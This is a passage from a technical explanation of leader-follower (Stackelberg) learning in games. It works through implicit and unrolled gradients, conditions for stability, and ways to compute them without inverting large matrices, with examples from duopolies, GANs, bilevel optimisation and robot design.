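If firm 1 follows its partial derivative, it ends up at the Nash quantity no matter how fast firm 2 adjusts. To reach the Stackelberg outcome, it has to compute the response term. This is easy in the duopoly, because the best response has a formula that can be differentiated directly. Most games have no such formula, so the *implicit gradient* gets the slope of the best response by differentiating the follower's optimality condition.

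### From the condition to the slope

If the follower is at a best response $r(x)$ and is free to move in every direction, its own gradient is zero there. The same holds for every nearby $x$:

$$\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial y}\big(x,r(x)\big)=0.$$

The left-hand side stays at zero as $x$ changes, so its derivative with respect to $x$ is zero too. Since $x$ enters both directly and through $r$, the chain rule gives

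$$C+H\,\frac{dr}{dx}=0,\qquad C=\frac{\partial^2f_2}{\partial y\,\partial x},\quad H=\frac{\partial^2f_2}{\partial y^2}.$$

The cross-derivative $C$ measures how far a move by the leader tilts the follower's cost, and $H$ is the follower's own curvature. Solving for the slope and substituting it into the leader's total derivative gives

$$\frac{dr}{dx}=-H^{-1}C,\qquad \frac{df_1}{dx}=\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x}-C^\top H^{-1}\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial y}.$$

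When a change in $x$ tilts the follower's cost, the follower moves until the cost's curvature brings its gradient back to zero, so a sharply curved cost means a small response. Every term on the right is a derivative at the current $x$ and $y$, so the leader doesn't need to know the best-response function $r$. But it needs the second derivatives of the follower's cost, which plain gradient play does not require.

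The implicit function theorem justifies this at a point where the follower's gradient is zero, provided that gradient is continuously differentiable and $H$ is invertible. Near the point, there is then exactly one continuously differentiable function $r$ that keeps the gradient at zero, and its slope is $-H^{-1}C$. This guarantee is only local. The theorem also holds at maxima of the follower's cost as well as minima, so the equilibrium test separately requires $H$ to be positive definite.

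In the duopoly, the follower's gradient is $q_1+2q_2-1$, so $H=2$, $C=1$ and the slope is $-\tfrac12$, as before. The leader's cost changes with $q_2$ at the rate $q_1$, so the response term is $-\tfrac12q_1$.

The quadratic example from the previous section, $f=-x^2+2xy-\tfrac12y^2$, gives a more surprising result. The follower's cost is $-f$, so $H=1$, $C=-2$ and the slope is 2. The leader's total derivative is

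$$\frac{df_1}{dx}=(-2x+2y)+2(2x-y)=2x.$$

The follower's action has dropped out. The leader moves according to $dx/dt=-2x$ and heads straight for the equilibrium whatever the follower does.

The same method works with any smooth equation that determines the follower's response, not only the condition that a gradient equals zero. If the response satisfies $y=T(x,y)$, for instance, differentiating gives the slope $(I-\partial T/\partial y)^{-1}\,\partial T/\partial x$. *Timing-Aware Two-Player Stochastic Games with Self-Triggered Control* (Pan and Zhu, 2025) proposes this for a defender and an attacker who each decide when to look at a system and how to act until they next look. The defender announces its policy first, and the attacker's best response solves a fixed-point equation, which Pan and Zhu differentiate to estimate how the defender should change its policy.

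### Why the extra term matters in a zero-sum game

Differentiating the follower's response seems unnecessary in a zero-sum game, because by Danskin's formula the response term is zero whenever the follower is exactly at its best response. In the quadratic example, substituting $y=2x$ into the partial derivative $-2x+2y$ gives $2x$, which is also the total derivative.

But while both players are learning, the follower is rarely at its best response. At $x=1$, $y=0$ the partial derivative is $-2$, so a leader who follows it increases $x$ and moves away from the equilibrium. The total derivative is $+2$ because the response term corrects for the follower's lag, so a leader who follows it decreases $x$ and moves toward the equilibrium. A Newton step, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation, would change the follower's action by $-H^{-1}\,\partial f_2/\partial y$. In a zero-sum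 game, the implicit gradient equals, to first order, the leader's partial derivative after the follower takes that step.

The term also changes stability at the equilibrium itself, although it is zero there. Stability depends on how the gradients change after a small displacement, and most small displacements take the follower off its response curve. In the example, the leader's row of the game Jacobian changes from $(-2,\,2)$ to $(2,\,0)$:

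$$J_S=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-2\tau&\tau\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 2 and $\tau$, so the equilibrium is stable at every ratio of learning rates. With partial derivatives, it is stable only when the follower learns more than twice as fast as the leader.

### Stable points in zero-sum games

Fiez and colleagues proved in 2019 that this is general. When the leader follows its total derivative and the follower its partial one, every stable stationary point of a zero-sum game is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. With subscripts for derivatives of $f$, the leader's total derivative is $f_x-f_{xy}f_{yy}^{-1}f_y$. The proof examines how this changes with $y$:

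$$\frac{\partial}{\partial y}\frac{df}{dx}=f_{xy}-f_{xy}f_{yy}^{-1}f_{yy}-\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial y}\,f_{xy}f_{yy}^{-1}\right)f_y.$$

The first two terms cancel. The third is zero at a stationary point, because $f_y=0$ there. The game Jacobian therefore has a block of zeros in its top right corner:

$$J_S=\begin{pmatrix}f_{xx}-f_{xy}f_{yy}^{-1}f_{yx}&0\\-f_{yx}&-f_{yy}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of such a block-triangular matrix are those of its two diagonal blocks. The top block is the leader's total second derivative, and the bottom block is the curvature of the follower's cost. Both are symmetric, so the eigenvalues are real and the players do not circle the point. The eigenvalues are all positive exactly when both blocks are positive definite, which is the second-derivative test for a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. Making the follower faster multiplies the bottom row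 by $\tau$, which does not change the sign of any eigenvalue, so stability does not require the ratio of the players' speeds to exceed a threshold.

Fiez and colleagues extended the result to finite steps in 2020. If the follower's learning rate is below $1/L$, where $L$ bounds the eigenvalues of the two blocks (with the leader's divided by $\tau$), the stable points of the update are exactly the differential Stackelberg equilibria. The update also avoids saddle points from almost every starting point. Near an equilibrium, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grows at most with $(\beta/\alpha)^2$, where $\beta$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of $f$'s second-derivative matrix and $\alpha$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the two blocks, again with the leader's divided by $\tau$. Dividing by $\tau$ makes $\alpha$ small when the follower learns much faster than the leader, so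 the guaranteed convergence is slower in that case.

These results, too, do not show that play will get near an equilibrium. They also need an invertible $H$, which rules out $f=xy$.

### Games that are not zero-sum

In a zero-sum game the leader's cost curves in $y$ by exactly $-H$, and this is why the two terms in the proof cancel. In general, the top right block is

$$\frac{\partial^2f_1}{\partial x\,\partial y}-C^\top H^{-1}\frac{\partial^2f_1}{\partial y^2}-\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial y}\,C^\top H^{-1}\right)\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial y},$$

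and nothing makes it zero. The leader's cost can curve in $y$ in any way, and $\partial f_1/\partial y$ need not be zero at the stationary point.

The consequences show up in a small game:

$$f_1=x^2-\tfrac32y^2,\qquad f_2=xy-\tfrac12y^2,\qquad J_S=\begin{pmatrix}2&-3\\\tau&-\tau\end{pmatrix}.$$

The origin maximizes the follower's cost. It also maximizes the leader's cost along the line $y=x$, where the follower's gradient is zero and the leader's cost is $-\tfrac12x^2$. Yet $J_S$ has trace $2-\tau$ and determinant $\tau$, so the origin is stable whenever $\tau$ is below 2. Reversing the sign of both costs makes the origin a Stackelberg equilibrium. It is then stable only when $\tau$ is above 2, so the implicit gradient still needs a faster follower outside zero-sum games.

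Fiez and colleagues therefore let the leader's learning rate shrink faster than the follower's, for example as $1/k$ against $1/k^{2/3}$ at step $k$, so that the ratio of the follower's rate to the leader's grows without limit. They assume that the follower's gradient steps would converge to $r(x)$ for any fixed $x$. The follower then tracks $r(x)$ as the leader moves, and the leader's path approaches ordinary gradient descent on $f_1(x,r(x))$. If this descent has a globally attracting point and the players' actions stay bounded, both players converge with probability one, even with noisy gradients. A second theorem shows that if play has come close to a stable Stackelberg equilibrium, then with high probability both players stay within any chosen small distance of it after a finite time.

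Fiez and colleagues warn that in general-sum games the players may cycle or converge to a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium. The small game suggests that these problems arise mainly at fixed ratios. When the follower has time to settle at a minimum of its cost, the leader descends a single function, whose stable points are local minima except in degenerate cases.

Real followers may still be learning when the leader moves again. *Finite-Time Convergence Rates in Stochastic Stackelberg Games with Smooth Algorithmic Agents* (2025) studies a decision-maker who faces several such agents. When the decision-maker changes its action, the equilibrium the agents are learning to play shifts, and the proposed algorithms keep this shift in proportion to the noise in the agents' learning.

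### Early experiments

In the noisy duopoly that Fiez and colleagues simulated, the leader gained at the follower's expense. By the model's formulas, the follower's profit falls from about 1,133 at the Nash quantities to 676 at the Stackelberg quantities.

The result is similar in their game on a circle, where both players want the same spot but also want to avoid each other. Each picks an angle $\theta_i$ and has the cost

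$$f_i=-\alpha_i\cos(\theta_i-\tfrac{\pi}{8})+\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the other player's angle. The weights $\alpha_i$ are 1.0 for the leader and 1.3 for the follower. At either Nash equilibrium the costs are $-0.77$ and $-1.30$. At either Stackelberg equilibrium they are $-0.81$ and $-1.05$. The leader moves closer to the preferred spot at $\pi/8$, from 1.17 radians away to 0.92, and the follower gives way a little. The players reached the expected equilibria even with noisy gradients.

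The other experiments, from 2019 and 2020, used generative adversarial networks, with the generator as leader. In the simplest, the generator had to learn the covariance matrix of Gaussian data in 3, 9 or 25 dimensions. The discriminator's payoff was linear in its weights apart from a quadratic penalty of strength $\eta$, so $H$ was just $\eta$ times the identity and easy to invert. Simultaneous gradient play cycled, while the implicit gradient reached the equilibrium in fewer steps. A one-dimensional version with a true variance of 1 and $\eta=0.2$ shows why. Under simultaneous play, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium are $0.1\pm2.0i$, and the players spiral in slowly. Under the implicit gradient, they are 0.40 and 19.8, so the players stop circling and the error shrinks about four times as fast, though the large eigenvalue limits the step size to about 0.1.

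In two further experiments, small networks learned to imitate mixtures of Gaussians. With four Gaussians, both methods produced good samples, and the eigenvalues suggested that both had stopped near points that pass the Stackelberg test but not the Nash test. With eight Gaussians arranged in a circle, simultaneous play cycled and performed poorly for much of training, while the generator trained with the implicit gradient soon came close to the true distribution. But the two methods used different learning-rate schedules. After 60,000 batches, the generator's learning rate had fallen to about 55% of its initial value in the implicit-gradient runs but was still above 99% in the others, so some of the improvement may come from the leader learning more slowly.

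In a final experiment, Fiez and colleagues trained a larger network on handwritten digits for 2,900 batches, and it produced realistic digits. They presented this as evidence that the method can handle networks with millions of parameters, but they did not compare the results with plain gradient play.

### Avoiding the inverse

A follower with a million weights has an $H$ with $10^{12}$ entries, which would take about four terabytes to store. But the leader doesn't need $H^{-1}$ itself, only its product with one vector. It can solve

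$$Hw=\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial y}$$

for $w$ and subtract $C^\top w$ from its partial derivative.

Multiplying $H$ by a vector is cheap even when $H$ is too large to store. For a fixed vector $v$,

$$Hv=\frac{\partial}{\partial y}\left(v^\top\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial y}\right).$$

A program computes the follower's gradient, takes its inner product with $v$, and backpropagates through the resulting number to get a *Hessian-vector product*. This takes a small multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary gradient and is exact apart from rounding. Taking the inner product with $w$ instead and differentiating with respect to $x$ gives $C^\top w$.

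Iterative methods solve for $w$ with these products alone. *Conjugate gradient* improves its estimate of $w$ once per product and chooses each search direction so that it does not undo earlier progress. It assumes that $H$ is symmetric and positive definite. The *Neumann series* is the matrix version of the geometric series:

$$H^{-1}=a\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(I-aH)^j.$$

The series converges if $H$ is positive definite and $a$ is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $H$. In practice, the program stops after a fixed number of terms. *Damping* replaces $H$ by $H+\eta I$ to keep nearly flat directions from producing very large responses, and can be used with either method.

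The accuracy of both methods depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of $H$ to the smallest. The table gives worst-case figures for $a$ equal to 1 over the largest eigenvalue.

| Method | Cost | Error | Products for 1% error at $\kappa=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct solution | $n^2$ stored numbers, about $n^3$ operations for $n$ weights | rounding only | – |
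| Conjugate gradient | one product per iteration | shrinks by $\frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1}$ per iteration | 27 |
| Neumann series | one product per term | shrinks by $1-\frac1\kappa$ per term | about 460 |
| Damping | almost nothing, and it lowers $\kappa$ | multiplies the response along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\eta}$ | – |

More iterations reduce the first two kinds of iterative error but not the error from damping, which moves the solution outside zero-sum games. In the duopoly, damping changes the slope that firm 1 assumes from $-\tfrac12$ to $-1/(2+\eta)$. With $\eta=2$, the firms settle at $q_1=0.4$ and $q_2=0.3$, which is neither the Stackelberg nor the Nash equilibrium. As $\eta$ grows, they approach the Nash quantities. In a zero-sum game, damping doesn't move the stationary points, because the response term is zero there, but too much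 damping can make them unstable. At equal learning rates, the quadratic example is stable only for $\eta$ below 3.

Fiez and colleagues found that five iterations of conjugate gradient were enough for their networks when each solve started from the previous answer. On problems small enough to check, the result matched the exact one to numerical precision. They warn that some solvers may fail when $H$ is poorly conditioned, and their networks needed damping, with $\eta$ set to 5,000 in the handwritten-digit experiment. This removes most of the follower's response in any direction with a curvature well below 5,000, so the leader may have been following something close to its partial derivative.

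### Designing a robot's body and controller together

*Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the implicit gradient to a game in which the follower's reward has no derivative with respect to the leader's design. The leader builds a simulated robot by adding and removing limbs and setting their dimensions, and the follower controls the finished body. Each player is a policy, a neural network that gives probabilities for its possible actions, and each maximises a reward. The derivative does not exist because a limb is either present or absent.

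The probabilities of the edits are smooth, however. Reinforcement learning uses them to estimate gradients from samples. It makes an action more likely in proportion to how well the action turned out, by averaging the gradient of the action's log-probability times the outcome. Dai and colleagues apply this device to both players at once. Let $x$ and $y$ now be the parameters of the body designer $\pi_1$ and the controller $\pi_2$, and let $J_2$ be the controller's expected reward. Up to a constant discount factor, the cross-derivative is

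$$\frac{\partial^2J_2}{\partial x\,\partial y}=\mathbb E\left[\Big(\sum_t\nabla_x\log\pi_1(a_t|s_t)\Big)\Big(\sum_{t'}\nabla_y\log\pi_2(a_{t'}|s_{t'})\,A_{t'}\Big)^{\!\top}\right].$$

Here $s$ is the current situation and $a$ is the action. The advantage $A$ measures how much better a control action turned out than the controller's average action. The first sum runs over the body edits and the second over the control actions that follow. Their product, averaged over many robots, estimates how making an edit more likely would change what the controller learns.

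Estimates of the controller's second-derivative matrix were too unstable to invert, so Dai and colleagues replace it with the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the action probabilities and never has negative eigenvalues. They add damping of 5 and solve with up to 20 iterations of conjugate gradient. The Fisher matrix contains no information about rewards, so the result approximates how the controller's next learning step would shift, rather than the slope of its true best response. To keep the update stable, they cap the response term at the size of the direct gradient and train both players with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discourages any single update from changing action probabilities by more than about 20%.

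The envelope objection applies here too. Apart from any reward for the edits themselves, the designer and the controller have the same objective, so the gradient of that shared objective with respect to the controller's parameters is zero once the controller is optimal. The response term can help only because the controller is still adapting to each new body.

The main comparison is with BodyGen, a 2025 method that uses the same networks and PPO but leaves out the response term. The table gives the average final reward over seven runs for six of the nine tasks.

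| Task | With response term | BodyGen | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1,335 | 1,303 | 2% |
| Cheetah (running) | 13,515 | 11,576 | 17% |
| Crawler | 11,048 | 9,099 | 21% |
| Pusher (moving a box) | 3,463 | 2,780 | 25% |
| Stairs, high steps | 6,004 | 4,685 | 28% |
| Stairs, low steps | 7,215 | 4,686 | 54% |

Across all nine tasks, the average gain was about 21%. Three older methods, two of them evolutionary, did much worse, and the best of the three scored 3,951 on Crawler. The new method needed about 39% fewer samples than BodyGen to reach a set level of performance, but a training run took 33 hours instead of 29.

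Dai and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from better design updates. They took ten checkpoints from a BodyGen run and trained each for one more round with each method. Performance rose by 0.39% with the response term and by 0.22% without it. On the low stairs, any damping between 0.5 and 10 worked well. Infinite damping, which removes the response term, did worse, as did no damping. Using the estimated second derivatives instead of the Fisher matrix cut the reward from about 6,000 to 2,500. Removing PPO's limit on updates made the response term harmful, and the reward on the low stairs fell to 1,257, far below BodyGen's.

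The comparison has some weaknesses. Dai and colleagues tuned the new method by grid search but ran BodyGen with its published settings. The advantage also disappeared under a heavy penalty for exceeding torque limits, where the two methods scored 3,133 and 3,122.

A more basic problem is that the response term in the printed update has the wrong sign. When a player maximises a reward, the second-derivative matrix at its best response is negative definite, but the Fisher matrix is positive. Replacing the second-derivative matrix with the Fisher matrix should therefore change the minus sign in front of the response term to a plus, but the printed formula keeps the minus. If the code does the same, the designer subtracts the effect that it should add, and something else must explain the gains.

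## The unrolled gradient: backpropagating through the follower's learning steps

The implicit gradient requires the leader to solve a linear system, and its slope is exact only if the follower is already at a best response. The *unrolled gradient* replaces the formula with a simulation. The leader runs some of the follower's learning steps on a copy and differentiates through them. One round goes like this:

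1. Copy the follower's current action $y$ into $y_0$.
2. Run $K$ gradient steps on the copy, $y_{j+1}=y_j-\eta\,\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial y}(x,y_j)$, and store every $y_j$.
3. Evaluate the leader's cost $f_1(x,y_K)$.
4. Backpropagate from that cost through all $K$ steps to $x$.
5. Move $x$ a small step down the resulting gradient.
6. Discard the copy and let the real follower take its own learning step.

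The leader never inverts a matrix, but it has to know the follower's cost and how the follower learns.

### The slope as a sum over steps

Let $H_j$ and $C_j$ be the follower's curvature and cross-derivative at $y_j$. Differentiating one step gives

$$\frac{dy_{j+1}}{dx}=(I-\eta H_j)\frac{dy_j}{dx}-\eta C_j .$$

The copy starts from a fixed number, so its first slope is zero, and after $K$ steps

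$$\frac{dy_K}{dx}=-\eta\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(I-\eta H_{K-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{j+1})\,C_j .$$

Each term is the push that $x$ gives the follower at step $j$, multiplied by the effect of all the later steps. If the curvature and cross-derivative are constant, this becomes

$$\frac{dy_K}{dx}=-\eta\sum_{m=0}^{K-1}(I-\eta H)^m\,C,$$

which is the Neumann series for the implicit gradient, cut off after $K$ terms. *From Sequential to Recursive* (2025) proves that the two gradients agree in the limit of infinitely many steps.

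Backpropagating through $K$ steps of size $\eta$ recovers a fraction $1-(1-\eta\lambda)^K$ of the follower's true response in a direction of curvature $\lambda$. It therefore recovers little of the response in nearly flat directions, much as if the Hessian were damped by about $1/(\eta K)$.

### Between Nash and Stackelberg

In the duopoly, a follower with step size 0.1 moves from $q_2$ to $0.8q_2+0.1(1-q_1)$. If the simulated copy of the follower starts at the best response, it stays there, but the derivative of its final quantity with respect to $q_1$ isn't zero, because the copy would have moved if $q_1$ had been slightly different. Each step multiplies this derivative by 0.8 and subtracts 0.1, so after $K$ steps it is $-\tfrac12(1-0.8^K)$. The leader settles at $q_1=1/(2+0.8^K)$.

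| Steps $K$ | Estimated slope | $q_1,\ q_2$ | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.1111 |
| 1 | −0.100 | 0.357, 0.321 | 0.1148 |
| 5 | −0.336 | 0.430, 0.285 | 0.1225 |
| 10 | −0.446 | 0.475, 0.263 | 0.1247 |
| Limit | −0.500 | 0.500, 0.250 | 0.1250 |

As the number of steps increases, the outcome moves gradually from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg equilibrium. The profit converges faster than the quantities, and five steps give the leader 82% of what it can gain by leading. The step size matters as much as the number of steps. With a step size of 0.5, a single step reaches the best response and gives the exact slope.

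Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, worked out when stopping early shifts the result like this. It does so in the duopoly because firm 1's quantity affects its profit directly as well as through firm 2. If the quantity acted only through firm 2, the total derivative would be the slope times $\partial f_1/\partial y$, which would be zero at the same point for any nonzero slope. Shaban and colleagues prove a version of this in many dimensions, under further conditions on the follower's problem. Their result applies to much of hyperparameter tuning, where a setting matters only through the model it produces.

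In zero-sum games, cutting the series short does not move the equilibrium, because the response term is zero there anyway. It does change stability. Take the earlier example $f=-x^2+2xy-\tfrac12y^2$, where the best response is $y=2x$, and let $a=(1-\eta)^K$ be the share of the follower's error that remains after $K$ steps. The leader's unrolled gradient is

$$2x+2a^2(y-2x).$$

If the leader instead let the follower take $K$ real steps and then used its own partial derivative, it would get $2x+2a(y-2x)$. Differentiating through the steps squares the remaining error. With $\eta=0.1$, two unrolled steps make the equilibrium stable at equal learning rates, and four make it stable at every ratio of learning rates. Under simultaneous gradient play, the follower must learn more than twice as fast as the leader for the equilibrium to be stable. In both this example and the duopoly, unrolling and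 a timescale separation have different effects, although Fiez and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their effects are the same.

Unrolling also works on $f=xy$, where the follower's curvature is zero and the implicit gradient does not exist. The leader's gradient becomes $y+2K\eta x$, and the extra term makes the players spiral inward instead of circling endlessly, provided both take small enough steps.

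### Memory and truncation

Backpropagation needs the stored values from every step, so its memory use grows with $K$. Shaban and colleagues compare the alternatives for a leader choosing $N$ numbers and a follower choosing $M$. The last column shows the results of their formulas for a leader choosing 1,000 numbers, a follower with a million weights, and 100 steps, counting only the main stored quantities.

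| Method | Time | Memory | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through all $K$ steps | proportional to $K$ | $MK$ | 100 million |
| Checkpointing | about twice as long | $M\sqrt K$ | 10 million |
| Forward mode | $N$ times as long | $MN$ | 1 billion |
| Backpropagation through the last $k=5$ steps | proportional to $k$ | $Mk$ | 5 million |

*Checkpointing* stores only some of the steps and recomputes the others during the backward pass. *Forward mode* updates the derivatives alongside the simulation, so it has no history to store. But it must carry one column of derivatives for each number the leader sets, so it suits a leader that sets only two or three.

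A follower's learning step contains a gradient, so backpropagating through the step means differentiating that gradient. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) uses forward mode for this outer derivative and combines it with checkpointing to save memory in a transformer with 489 million parameters.

*Truncated backpropagation* runs all the follower's learning steps but differentiates through only the last few, so its gradient is biased. If the follower's cost is strongly convex, the bias shrinks exponentially with the number of steps differentiated. Shaban and colleagues tested this on 5,000 images of handwritten digits, half of them with wrong labels. The leader chose a weight for each image, and the follower trained a classifier on the weighted images for 100 steps. Differentiating through all 100 steps gave a test accuracy of 88.33%. Differentiating through only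 the last five gave 88.05% in about half the time, and through only the last one gave 87.50%. The truncated versions lost little accuracy even though they did not reach a point where the leader's true gradient was zero.

Training the follower for fewer steps also saves computation, but in one of their experiments it reduced accuracy more than differentiating only the last step did. When the task was to recognise handwritten characters from one example each, accuracy was 97.7% with a follower that trained for 50 steps, only the last of which was differentiated. Accuracy fell to 96.6% with a follower that trained for a single step, although each round was four times faster.

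Two other methods remove the bias but make the gradients noisier. *Efficient Optimization of Loops and Limits with Randomized Telescoping Sums* (2019) draws the number of steps at random and gives later steps extra weight to compensate for runs that stop before reaching them. *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) uses forward mode along a few random directions instead of all $N$.

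### When more steps make the slope worse

The follower's action can approach its best response while the estimated slope moves away from the true one. Let the follower's cost be $\tfrac12xy^2-y$, so that its best response is $1/x$. At $x=1$ the best response is 1 and its slope is $-1$. Start the copy at $y=-4$ with step size 0.1:

| Steps $K$ | Copy's action (best response 1) | Estimated slope (true slope −1) |
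|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | 0 |
| 8 | −1.15 | +1.34 |
| 20 | 0.39 | +0.47 |
| 50 | 0.97 | −0.85 |

After 20 steps the copy has covered most of the distance, but a leader who relied on the slope would still expect the follower to move in the wrong direction. While $y$ is negative, a larger $x$ makes the copy climb faster, and these early contributions to the slope take many more steps to fade.

Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Unrolling*, analysed this for followers with quadratic costs. Their bound on the slope's error is the product of two factors, one that shrinks exponentially with the number of steps and one that grows linearly. At the step size that makes the follower converge fastest, the bound can rise to the order of the condition number, and it peaks after roughly that many steps. For step sizes below $\sqrt2/L$, where $L$ is the follower's largest curvature,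 the bound never rises, but the follower converges more slowly. This guarantee assumes that changing $x$ does not tilt the follower's cost at the starting point. The example above violates that assumption, and its error grows even though the step size is far below the limit. The error also rose and then fell when they fitted ridge and logistic regressions, although their theory does not cover logistic regression.

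Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, extended the analysis beyond quadratics. Their remedy is to run the early steps without differentiating them. In the example, differentiating only the last 30 of the 50 steps gives a slope of $-0.87$, slightly better than differentiating all 50, and requires 40% less storage. It also saves computing time, because backpropagating through a step takes three to four times as long as running it. They estimate that the time needed for 500 differentiated steps is enough to run 800 steps and differentiate the last 400.

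Starting the copy at the best response also helps, since 20 steps are then enough for a slope of $-0.88$. The algorithm at the start of this section gets this benefit once play has settled, because each copy starts where the real follower already is.

### Unrolled or implicit?

When the follower has converged, the implicit gradient usually takes less computation than unrolling for the same accuracy. Unrolling can do no better than the Neumann series, which needs many more steps than conjugate gradient when the condition number is large. Shaban and colleagues object that followers rarely converge fully in practice. The implicit formula then has an error that the leader cannot control, while the unrolled gradient is still the exact derivative of the simulated steps. Unrolling can also tune the follower's learning rate, which the implicit gradient cannot do because the learning rate has no effect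 on a best response.

Recent measurements favour different methods, partly because they test different things. *Time Without Timesteps* (2026) differentiates through a simulated ring of oscillators. Where the simulation's updates converged, the unrolled and implicit gradients agreed to about five digits. In one test, going from 2 to 160 unrolled steps raised the unrolled gradient's memory use from 108 to 472 megabytes, while the implicit gradient used 169 throughout. With stronger coupling, the updates no longer converged, and the unrolled gradient was off by a factor of 83. The implicit gradient stayed within 0.04% of the correct value because Newton's method could still find the solution. The duopoly behaves the same way if firm 2's step size is 1.1. Ten unrolled steps then give a slope of about $+2.6$, while the implicit formula still gives $-\tfrac12$.

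*AlignedHPO* (2026), which tunes the settings of a training loss, found that the implicit gradient took the most time and memory. With five Neumann terms, it took 974 milliseconds and 3,056 mebibytes. Ordinary backpropagation took 162 milliseconds and 2,061 mebibytes, and using forward mode for the outer derivative reduced these to 81 milliseconds and 1,703 mebibytes. But the two faster methods compute only a local gradient, so the comparison covers time and memory, not accuracy.

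Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, did compare accuracy. Many large-scale methods unroll a single step, which amounts to assuming that the follower's objective has the same curvature in every direction. Liao and colleagues instead approximate the curvature of each layer of the network by a product of two small matrices that are quick to invert. On a regression with 500 unknowns and 100 data points, the error in the inverse of the curvature matrix was 49% with the equal-curvature assumption, 7.8% with ten iterations of conjugate gradient, and 0.8% with their approximation. That test suits their method unusually well, since the approximation is exact for linear regression apart from sampling error.

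The gap was much smaller in a practical task, where the leader learned to weight training images so that a classifier would not neglect rare classes. The implicit gradient beat one-step unrolling in nine of ten settings, but by more than one percentage point in only two, so an inaccurate gradient can evidently be good enough for training.

In some games the implicit system is too large to write down. *Differentiable Equilibrium Computation with Decision Diagrams* (Sakaue and Nakamura, 2021) studies a planner who sets the capacities of a network, after which many users choose routes or sets of links. The number of choices can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and the implicit system generally grows with it. Sakaue and Nakamura instead backpropagate through an equilibrium solver. The usual solver shifts users towards the best option at each step, and this option does not change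 when the planner adjusts a capacity slightly, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Their version spreads users smoothly across the options, favouring the better ones, and uses a compact data structure to avoid listing every option. The solver's error falls as the inverse square of the number of steps, which keeps the stored computation short.

### Unrolled GANs

The best-known early use of unrolling in a game was in image generation. A GAN's generator often suffers from *mode collapse*, producing only a few kinds of image. Its best response to a fixed discriminator is to produce only the image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, and the generator switches to another.

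*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) updates the generator in a way that accounts for the discriminator's response. Each generator update differentiates through $K$ simulated future steps of the discriminator, while the real discriminator trains as usual. The resulting response term penalises collapse because the simulated discriminator has already begun to reject whatever the generator overproduces. This term is absent at $K=0$ and, by Danskin's formula, vanishes as $K$ goes to infinity, so the method relies on a discriminator that is still adapting.

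On a toy dataset of eight clusters in a ring, an ordinary GAN kept jumping from one cluster to the next, while a GAN trained with ten unrolled steps covered all eight. A harder test used images made of three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. The table shows how many of these combinations appeared among 25,600 generated samples.

| Size of discriminator relative to generator | $K=0$ | $K=1$ | $K=5$ | $K=10$ |
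|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Metz and colleagues had to use small networks to see this effect, since reasonably sized ones covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. A single unrolling step did not reliably help. It lowered the count in the second row, though within the noise, and made the range of colours less accurate in another experiment. On small photographs, unrolling seemed to make the samples more varied, but they looked no better. When Metz and colleagues searched each model for its closest match to a training image, the ten-step model had the best match for 61% of images and the ordinary GAN for less than 1%.

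The computation needed for each generator update grows in proportion to $K$, and unrolling did not become standard. Fiez and Ratliff's 2020 image experiments instead used a penalty and a faster-learning discriminator. Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, later replaced GANs in most image generation.

### Treating the opponent as an algorithm

An unrolled GAN approximates a discriminator that responds perfectly. Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, drop the perfect opponent altogether. Finding the worst reply is NP-hard when $f$ is not concave in $y$, so no real opponent can be counted on to find it. They therefore define the opponent as the algorithm it runs. If $A(x)$ is the action that the algorithm returns after $T$ steps, the leader minimises

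$$g(x)=f(x,A(x)).$$

The opponent may also have several algorithms and use whichever gives the best result.

The opponent restarts each round from a point that does not depend on $x$, so $g$ is a fixed function and the leader faces an ordinary minimisation problem, in which it can make steady progress without cycling. In an unrolled GAN, the discriminator keeps its weights, so the generator's objective changes from round to round. Fiez and colleagues prove that noisy gradient steps bring the leader to an approximate stationary point of $g$, with an error of $\epsilon$, in a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$. If the opponent's algorithms are not random, another method needs roughly $1/\epsilon^3$ gradient computations. Both guarantees hold from any starting point, unlike the local results for gradient descent-ascent and the implicit gradient.

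They require $f$ to be bounded and smooth, and the opponent's output to vary smoothly with $x$. Algorithms that project the action back into a permitted set can fail the second condition. Gradient ascent satisfies it, but the sensitivity of its output to $x$ may grow as $(1+\eta L)^T$ over $T$ steps, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradients of $f$ change. With $\eta L=0.1$, this factor is 2.6 after ten steps and about 14,000 after a hundred, and the bound on the number of rounds grows with roughly its fourth power. If $f$ is concave in $y$, the sensitivity grows only in proportion to $T$.

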